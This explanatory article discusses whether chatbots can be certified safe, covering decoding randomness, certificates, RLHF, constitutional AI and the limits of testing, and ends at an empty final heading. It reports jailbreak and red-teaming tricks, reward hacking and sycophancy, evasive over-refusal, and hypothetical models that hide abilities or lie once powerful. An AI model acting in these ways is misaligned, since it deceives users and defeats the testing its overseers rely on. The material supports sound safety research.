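# Certifying Chatbots as Safe: Testing Across All Topics or Within a Bounded Domain

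## What it means to certify a chatbot safe

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system that runs on a language model and takes questions on any topic. People bring medical, legal, technical and private questions to the same system, and a bad answer can hurt them or help them hurt somebody else. A regulator, a hospital or a corporate buyer may therefore want a certificate, meaning a checkable statement that a named system keeps a named kind of failure below a stated limit under stated conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but testers can run only a finite number of them, while users can ask practically anything. Researchers disagree about whether a certificate can cover every topic or makes sense only within a domain, which is a bounded set of topics, users and uses.

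### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks one token. That token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The scores depend on numerical settings that developers fix during training, first on a huge body of text and then, for most chatbots, on paid raters' rankings of answers.

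A language model gives token i the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer asks a support system about a refund. The model has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at a temperature of 1 give probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so it denies about one in fifty customers who type the same words. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of a denial to 7.9%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces it to 0.1%. A tester who tries the prompt only once will probably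 not see a denial.

Answers often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though this makes the decoder greedy and should remove the variation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. When the team installed routines that keep the order of addition constant, all 1,000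 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Users rarely interact with a model alone. The company that offers a chatbot adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), filters that block certain questions or answers, and often tools such as web search or a customer database. Two products can share one model and behave quite differently, so it matters which of these components a tester has examined. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes a test suite from an industry consortium, left filters and safety-related system prompts out of the tested systems for simplicity. Its scores therefore describe the underlying models, and a product with filters could do better or worse. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and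 Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the same problem with a coffee pot. A standard for the pot's cord cannot support a claim about the pot's electrical safety if it does not cover the heating element.

### The parts of a certificate

Engineers who certify aircraft and railway signals have long worked with such claims. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assured system as one for which there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur very rarely, where "rarely" is given as a number, such as once in a million demands. Such a claim about a chatbot has six parts.

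Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about non-prescription painkillers. The middle column below lists the six parts of one certificate for this chatbot. Each entry in the right column shows a change to one part, with the other five unchanged.

| Part | A version that testers can check | The same part, changed |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model version 3.2 with its present system prompt and filter, all frozen | "Our chatbot", whatever model runs behind the name |
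| Inputs | Conversations like those in a random sample of this year's customer traffic | Any message that anyone could type |
| Harm | The chatbot recommends a dose above the maximum on the package | The chatbot gives harmful advice |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 | Never |
| Confidence | 95% | Complete certainty |
| Against whom | Customers who want a correct answer | Attackers who want the chatbot to fail |

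A pharmacist can test the claim in the middle column by reading about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If none contains an excessive dose, the claim holds at 95% confidence, provided that later customers ask similar questions.

If the chatbot's version changes, the 3,000 conversations become evidence about a system that is no longer running. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new model behind an old name. Widening the inputs to "any message" causes a different problem. The pharmacist was estimating a failure rate, the probability that a conversation drawn from a stated distribution ends in a stated harm. "Any message that anyone could type" doesn't specify how often each message occurs, so there is no distribution to sample from and no rate to estimate.

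The term "harmful advice" doesn't specify which answers to count. Pharmacists can check against the package whether a dose is too high, but two of them might well disagree about whether a breezy remark about side effects was harmful. The percentage means nothing until someone specifies the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure.

If the claim includes the word "never", it is usually false as well as unprovable. The formula above gives every token a probability greater than zero, so a decoder that samples from the whole vocabulary has some chance, however small, of writing any sentence, including one that recommends a lethal dose. Designers can make the decoder ignore improbable tokens or put a strict filter behind the model, but then somebody has to prove that the cut-off or filter catches every such sentence. Sampling also cannot give complete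 certainty, because the failures may be among the conversations that the pharmacist did not read.

A safety claim based on a random sample of honest customers may not hold against attackers. Attackers write adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make the system fail, and can reuse one that works as often as they like. The sample may contain none of these prompts. A model can still be certified against a stated collection of attacks. *Lumos* (2025) reports statistical certificates that give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safe response. One experiment tried 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (adversarial prompts that get round a model's safety training) on each of ten prompts. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the lower bound on one prompt was 0.79, so at least 79% of responses should be safe. On another prompt, with the same model and method, the *upper* bound was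 0.21, so at most 21% should be safe. Neither bound covers new kinds of jailbreak invented after the test.

### Testing, evaluation, audit, proof and certification

People discussing AI often use these words interchangeably, although each refers to a different activity. In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, testing means determining some characteristic of an object by a specified procedure. Testing only produces information. Someone else then decides whether that information shows that the product meets the requirements, and issues a statement saying so, called an "attestation". Later checks, called surveillance, can help show that the statement is still valid.

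AI researchers prefer the looser word "evaluation." Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, use it both for measuring a system's accuracy and for studying its effects on people, such as whether it burdens one group more than another. An audit checks records and procedures against stated requirements. The pharmacy's auditor might ask who approves changes to the system prompt, or whether the developers saw the test questions in advance, and can do so without questioning the chatbot.

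A formal proof derives its conclusion from a mathematical description of the system. It covers every case in the description, tested or not, but applies to the real product only as far as the description matches it. For aircraft software, engineers combine analysis of the design with testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand the internal workings of machine learning models well enough for this, and they prefer to surround a model with simpler components that can catch its errors. Proofs of narrower properties exist. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) sets out a way to bound the probability that a model produces specified off-topic responses.

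Certification in the regulatory sense is an attestation by an independent third party. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for it. When the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the international definition, includes a note that an attestation does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Computer scientists also use "certificate" for a bound established by calculation, whoever carries it out, and *Lumos* belongs to this tradition. A sound bound can still leave open whether 79% is good enough for a pharmacy. A safety case can connect the two senses. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a certifier can accept or reject it.

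### Exhaustive tests, samples and lists of hazards

Exhaustive testing means trying every input the system could receive. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only 20 tokens, and many conversations run far longer. If the decoder samples its output, each input would also need many runs.

In sampled testing, testers try a manageable number of inputs and infer the failure rate for the rest. The inference depends on how they choose those inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby require random selection from the "operational profile", the pattern of demands on the system in actual use, and say that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests. Researchers usually write benchmark questions to probe particular weaknesses, so a 2% failure rate on a benchmark may be far from the rate among users.

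Many safety tests work from a list of hazards. A test's coverage is the share of that list, or of another defined set of inputs, topics or safety claims, that its questions exercise. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), for example, has 100 English prompts spread over five areas of harm. It covers its whole list of areas but almost none of the inputs a user could write. Its documentation states that a lack of unsafe responses shows only that the test found no risks.

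Few people claim that a chatbot can be tested exhaustively. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) acknowledges that evaluation cannot catch every potential harm, partly because no one tests for failures that no one has anticipated. People disagree about whether sampled tests across many topics and hazards can substitute for exhaustive testing well enough to support a certificate.

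### The two positions

Supporters of testing across all topics would certify the general-purpose chatbot itself. Testers would sample widely, attack the system on purpose, examine it together with its safeguards and keep monitoring it after release. A random sample can support an estimate of the overall failure rate without including every topic. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) proposes combining benchmarks with specific tests for general systems, including attempts to bring out unintended capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that developers can already produce safety cases with existing techniques, though more capable systems will probably need research breakthroughs. It adds that a wide scope, where assurance is possible, gives society more beneficial uses of the system. Some developers and advocacy groups have asked for approval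 of the general model itself. In comments to NTIA, OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and others called for safety evaluations before deployment. Smaller firms objected that compulsory licences would protect established companies from competition.

Some researchers would certify a system only for a stated domain. Wang and colleagues argue that a system built for one task gives evaluators a clear target, a bounded set of inputs and reproducible results, while a general-purpose model offers none of these. They want regulators to focus on particular uses. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards depend on how people use a tool, so engineers can list what might go wrong with a specific application, but hardly with a tool whose applications are unknown. In a 2024 abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres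 contend that "undefined systems" such as artificial general intelligence cannot be appropriately tested for safety. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's principles for AI, limits its central claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". On this view, an assessor could approve a pharmacy's chatbot for questions about painkillers but would need new evidence before approving the same model for tax advice.

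## How raters' rankings train a chatbot to avoid harm

A language model trained only on web text only continues text. If someone asks it how to open a neighbour's lock, it may write instructions, a joke or more questions about locks, since any of these could follow on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers narrow this gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who are paid to compare or score answers under written instructions, choose between answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

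### Demonstrations, rankings and the reward model

Ouyang's team at OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion adjustable settings, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, most of which they had invented themselves. The other prompts came from customers using an OpenAI test page. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

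People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so in the second step the raters ranked answers by the model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater saw between four and nine answers and put them in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model is itself a language model, but the team replaced its final layer so that it gives a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

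P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot whether she can double her dose of a painkiller. Answer A gives the maximum dose on the package and refers her to the pharmacist. Answer B tells her that a double dose is usually fine. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, a difference of 1.2. It predicts that a rater would choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77 times out of 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.3 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

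During training, the reward model's loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if she chose B, and the training algorithm changes the scores more when the loss is larger. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, and chess ratings use the same idea. If 23 raters in 100 choose B, the gap between the scores settles at about 1.2 whatever their reason, whether they were careless, had different values or knew something about the drug that the other 77 did not.

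### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

The third step needs no new ratings. A program draws one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the chatbot writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang's team ran this cycle for 256,000 answers, looking for the settings that maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(w) ]

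Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares π(y|x), the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer, with π₀(y|x), the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning. The team set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.02. If training has made each of ten tokens about 2.7 times as probable as before, the logarithm of the ratio is 10 and the answer loses 0.2 points. With 100 such tokens, it loses 2 points, which more than cancels a score of 1.5. The penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data.

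The last term rewards the chatbot for predicting ordinary web text, w. Without this term, the chatbot got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and adding it reversed much of the decline.

Developers differ on how much the penalty matters. At Anthropic, the company behind Claude, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and suspected that the penalty might not be needed at all.

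### The founding experiments

The method was first used to train game players and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people recognise easily but cannot express as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. With 700 such comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the program learned substantially on most of the seven games but never beat the first level of Qbert. The team assumed from the start that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

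OpenAI extended the method to a broad range of written requests to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The effect on harmful output was smaller and depended on the wording of the request. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues, who had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it obeys harmful instructions.

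Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot directly for harmlessness, using about 44,000 comparisons for harm alongside 118,000 for helpfulness. For the harm comparisons, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and marked the *more* harmful of two answers. A later Anthropic experiment compared a chatbot trained only to be helpful with one trained on both sets of comparisons. It used 64 hand-picked hostile prompts, with 256 answers to each, and a scoring model trained on raters' judgments graded the answers from 0 to 4 for harm. As training went on, the scores rose for the chatbot trained only to be helpful and fell for the other. The scores compare the two training methods and do not estimate a failure rate among users.

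### Who the raters are and how far they agree

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It selected people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%. Anthropic recruited in the United States, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays workers by the task. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. Among 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, one was Black and none was over 54.

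The instructions left much to the raters' judgment. OpenAI's guidance for final evaluations defined harmless answers as those that cause no physical, psychological or social harm, and listed bad real-world advice as an example to avoid. Raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and didn't involve a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would prefer to get from a customer assistant. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. Its red-teaming instructions suggested tricks, such as thanking the chatbot for yesterday's tips on robbing a bank and asking for more.

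Raters often disagree. In OpenAI's project, two raters chose the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both err independently and equally often, each departs from the common judgment about one time in six. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters in only about 63% of comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reported that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons beforehand, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear standards. Taking the majority of three raters' choices raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But that triples the cost, and Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater judge most comparisons to save money.

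The companies describe their pay favourably. Anthropic says it tried to pay all workers significantly above California's minimum wage and raised the rate per task when slower models made the work take longer. It warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed, while six found the work repetitive. The survey is weak evidence about working conditions because the employer asked the questions and about half the team did not answer.

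### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Refusing is the safest answer to any question, but a chatbot that always refuses is useless. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict in their reward models. A model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained mainly on harmlessness data did equally badly at picking the more helpful answer. Training on a mixture of the two worked, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

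Many early versions of the chatbots mistakenly recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the way they collected the data. A chatbot can score well on a hostile prompt just by recognising it and writing "I can't answer that." Because raters had marked the worse of two answers, the data contained many examples of what to avoid, but hardly any thoughtful replies that explained the objection and tried to talk the user out of a harmful plan. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

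Measured harmlessness also depends on what the raters are told to value. In later tests, Anthropic asked raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between the purely helpful chatbot and the one trained on both sets was much smaller than in the first study. The researchers attribute this mainly to the new instruction, though they had also switched to a different supplier of raters. A certifier who reads that one chatbot is "more harmless" than another therefore needs to see the instructions the raters were given.

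### Written rules and feedback from other models

Human labels are expensive, and tens of thousands of them don't provide a readable rule. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced all human labels for harm with a model's judgments based on a short list of written principles they called a constitution.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, researchers give a hostile prompt, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, to a chatbot trained only to be helpful. After it answers, they instruct it to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles and then rewrite it, and they repeat this with other principles. They then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each hostile prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them under a randomly drawn principle. One principle is to choose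 the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities, say 80% for one answer and 20% for the other, replace a rater's choice. The rest of the training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harm. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts, and compared the finished chatbots more than 18,000 times. They judged the new chatbots less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human labels. The new chatbots also almost never gave evasive answers. The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should write them in future.

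By 2026, researchers had many variations to choose from. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists constitutions, models trained as critics, and rubrics (lists of criteria that a model uses to grade an answer). It cites 2025 work by the Kimi Team, which develops the Chinese chatbot Kimi, as an example of rubric use. *AMARIS* (2026), a system for revising rubrics during training, gives an example rubric that adds one point for acknowledging the user's premise, subtracts two for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user to please them), and adds three for recognising and refusing a harmful instruction. An answer that acknowledges the premise and refuses gets four points, while one that acknowledges the premise, flatters the user and complies gets minus one.

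Developers can use rubrics to train a model for a single domain. *Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 health prompts with program-generated criteria. On 500 other health prompts, graded against criteria written by experts, the model scored higher than a copy trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers in both training and the final test. If it overrates certain phrases, the trained model may have learned to use them, which would raise its test score without improving its answers.

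Outside work can build on the constitution that Anthropic now publishes for Claude. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a model the full text and several candidate answers, then has it pick the best one and explain the choice in two or three sentences. The paper also grades answers on separate items drawn from the constitution and other sources. Each item has an adjustable weight, so readers can see how much a point of harmlessness counts relative to a point of helpfulness.

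Model feedback now supplements human rankings, and in some experiments it has replaced the human labels for harm. These experiments don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's training still depends on human rankings, so a certifier would have to ask its developer. Written rules make the certifier's work easier in one respect, because a certifier can read 16 principles in a few minutes. But a model still has to apply them to particular answers, and its mistakes affect the training just as a rater's would.

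### Why training produces a tendency and not a guarantee

Training aims to maximise the chatbot's average score, which a rare disastrous answer barely lowers. If ordinary answers score 1, but on one prompt in 10,000 the chatbot recommends a lethal dose and scores −20, the average falls by only 0.0021. A slightly friendlier tone that added 0.01 to every other answer would more than make up for it. Bai and colleagues use the reward model's score directly because earlier work did, and they suggest that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst answers. Even then, the algorithm would only make such answers less likely, and only if the prompts that provoke them came up in training.

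More than 96% of OpenAI's training data was in English. Nearly half of the customer prompts behind the rankings asked the model to generate text, such as a story. About 7% of the training prompts contained sensitive content. If that share holds for the whole set, raters ranked answers to roughly 2,300 sensitive prompts, covering all kinds of sensitive topics.

The reward model extrapolates to everything else, sometimes badly. One of Anthropic's test questions was about how American presidential elections work. The better answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but gave wrong numbers of electors. The reward model scored this second answer far higher. Bai and colleagues note that researchers had written it by hand, while the reward model had trained only on answers by language models. Reward models also became less accurate as the answers improved.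 One predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time on answers from the earliest chatbot, but only 67% on answers from the latest ones.

Raters make mistakes, above all on subjects they don't know. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts, and found that they often preferred answers with broken web links. OpenAI generally told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This avoids some bad labels, but the most specialised questions, where a layperson could not spot a dangerous answer, then get the least feedback. A chatbot can also pick up habits from how raters judge answers. OpenAI encouraged its raters to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately.

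Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because the algorithm searches for whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. To test for the same effect in chatbots, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train the chatbot. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave the chatbot higher scores than the second, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting quirks of the first. Feedback from models has the same weakness. When Anthropic over-trained its constitutional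 chatbots, they answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The problem also affects products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

Developers can limit the damage. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. They also collected comparisons on their newest chatbots and retrained the reward model about once a week. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the refreshed data. Each round corrects the errors that raters notice in the current chatbot's answers, but the next round of optimisation can expose others.

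Defenders of broad training reply that a chatbot doesn't need feedback on every topic, because what it learns on some topics carries over to the rest. There is good evidence for this. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were very rare in its training data. Raters who had produced none of its training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. Anthropic's reward model gave lower scores to harmful remarks in conversations that other researchers had collected with different chatbots.

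The carry-over is uneven, though. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of prompts with false premises in training. They chose the prompts that illustrate success with French and code, and did not measure these abilities quantitatively. Their examples show that a chatbot can carry good behaviour into a new area, but not how often it would fail on, say, French questions about painkiller doses.

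## Why testing cannot cover every topic

A chatbot's training leaves open how often it fails on questions that no rater saw. Testers can ask it some of those questions, but several researchers argue that no amount of asking will settle the matter for a general-purpose chatbot. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can hold more different conversations with a chatbot than anyone could ever test.
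2. Good answers in the tested conversations are weak evidence about the rest, unless somebody knows why the chatbot gave them.
3. For language models, nobody knows this.
4. Therefore no test programme can certify a chatbot safe on all topics.

A separate, logical version of the argument starts from a theorem of the 1930s about what people can learn by watching a program run.

### Counting the conversations

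Hydari and Iqbal assumed a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens when they counted the possible 20-token sequences, each about 15 English words long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵), the number of possible prompts of that length rises to (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶. If the chatbot accepts conversations of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs is a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros.

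Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, compares this problem with chess in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He says a chessboard has at least 10¹¹¹ possibilities and calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". The number is finite for any chatbot that limits the length of a conversation, but it is still too large for testers to try every prompt.

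Most of these prompts are gibberish that no customer would type, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. If only ten tokens on average make sense after the words so far, there are 10²⁰ sensible prompts of 20 tokens. The machine that tests a billion prompts a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all once.

Grouping prompts into classes is more promising. Thousands of customers may ask whether they can double a dose of ibuprofen, and if the chatbot treats all their wordings alike, a single test covers them. Software testers often divide inputs this way and try a few from each class. But 1,000 topics, 50 languages, 20 kinds of user and 100 typical conversation histories would make 100 million classes. A computer could run one test for each, but a pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need about a thousand working years to read the results.

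However, testers choose these classes, and a model may respond to differences in wording between prompts that they consider equivalent. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) mention models that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and others that took any text with the word "cat" to contradict whatever came before it. In his July 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell reports that ChatGPT said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other.

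The language matters too. InstructGPT, for example, replied in English to instructions in other languages. The history of the conversation also matters. Russell describes a long exchange in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love for a journalist and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. Finally, the harm can depend on who is asking. If a healthy adult and someone with liver disease ask the same question about a drug dose, an answer that is safe for the first can injure the second.

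All of these systems are several years old, so the examples don't show how often a current chatbot fails because of a prompt's wording or language. But they show that testers can't assume a chatbot will handle every prompt in a class the same way, and have to run more tests to check.

### Why success in a test may not carry over

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a system works even when it has too many possible inputs to test. A computer's processor can multiply about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs of 64-bit whole numbers. Nobody has tried them all, but engineers can prove from the circuit's design that it multiplies correctly. If they didn't know the design, they would have to rely on the pairs they had tried. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, remarked in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1,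 Provability Is Σ1*, treat his remark as the practical form of a mathematical result about safety.

Arvan explains the role of such knowledge with crash tests. A car that does well in a crash test will probably protect its passengers on the road, because engineers designed the frame to reduce the force that reaches the people inside and so know why it did well. Stanovsky and colleagues make the same comparison with the formula F = m × a, where the force on a car equals its mass times its acceleration, or in a crash its deceleration. A slower crash means less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that withstands a collision at 50 km/h should withstand a similar one at any lower speed, and testers don't have to repeat the crash at each of those speeds. Drug trials also depend on theory. If researchers have reason to think the right dose depends on body weight, they can recruit patients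 of different weights and apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

Stanovsky and colleagues then imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy for children. The test contains six requests, some dangerous and some safe, and the toy handles all of them correctly. But every dangerous request happens to include the word "help", as in "Can you help me build a bomb?", and no safe request does. The toy may have learned to refuse dangerous requests, or just requests that contain "help". Both rules produce a perfect score, but a toy that follows the second will give bomb instructions to a child who asks without saying "help". The regulator could add requests to distinguish these two rules, but other rules would fit the longer test equally well.

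In *Scientific American*, Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until you gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". Every observation before that moment fits both rules. That date has passed, but the example works with any future date. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably establish which rule a language model has learned, and says he proved this in a peer-reviewed paper in *AI & Society*.

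This reasoning proves too much, because it applies equally to bridges. Every observation of a bridge fits both the rule that it will stand and the rule that it will stand until a certain date and then collapse. People reject the second rule because nothing known about steel would make a bridge behave that way. Arvan therefore needs a specific reason to doubt that language models will behave in use as they do in tests. He says that models can recognise tests, give the answers that testers want and hide their abilities. If true, this would justify that doubt. But it is a claim about how particular models behave, which researchers can investigate, and it does not follow from the number of possible rules.

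### Products approved from samples

Regulators approve many products that nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, and they ask only that regulators use the best causal theory available at the time. They argue that scientists can correct this theory when a drug or a car causes unexpected harm, but that deep learning has no such theory.

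Their thalidomide example only partly supports this reply. Companies sold the drug for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The US drug regulator then required more rigorous clinical trials, stricter safety tests, and proof of safety and effectiveness before sale. These are mainly requirements for better testing, which a company can meet without knowing exactly how its drug works.

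Trials work without a full explanation because the patients in them resemble later patients. If researchers randomly sample the people who will take the drug, statistics alone can support a limit on the rate of harm. The same is true of the pharmacy's 3,000 conversations. Researchers need theory to extend a result beyond the group they sampled, such as from adults to unborn children or from this year's customers to next year's. This need arises constantly with chatbots. Human bodies change little from one decade to the next, but a developer may replace a model within months, and users think of new things to ask. Attackers also search for whatever the testers missed.

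Licences for people are a harder comparison for the critics to answer. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, knows nothing about how the learner's brain works, and approves the learner for every road in the country. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that the law can hold people to account afterwards, but punishment cannot reform an AI system, so society needs checks in advance. Arvan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that tests cannot establish that a model shares human values, so he would rely on the measures society uses for people, including police, the military and social incentives.

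Another reason to trust the driving test, which neither answer addresses, is that millions of people have passed it and the authorities know how they drove afterwards. Such a track record can partly replace an explanation. If a company froze a model and it answered a hundred million questions about painkillers without recommending an overdose, that would be good evidence that it would answer similar questions safely, even if no one understood the model. But a new version would start without such a record.

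Stanovsky and colleagues think a benchmark of typical user requests would not fill the gap, because developers keep revising their models until they pass, and a model can pass because of quirks in the questions. They add that researchers have seen this even with hidden benchmarks. This is a good reason not to reuse test questions, but testers can avoid the problem by drawing fresh conversations for each version of a model.

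### What researchers can explain about language models

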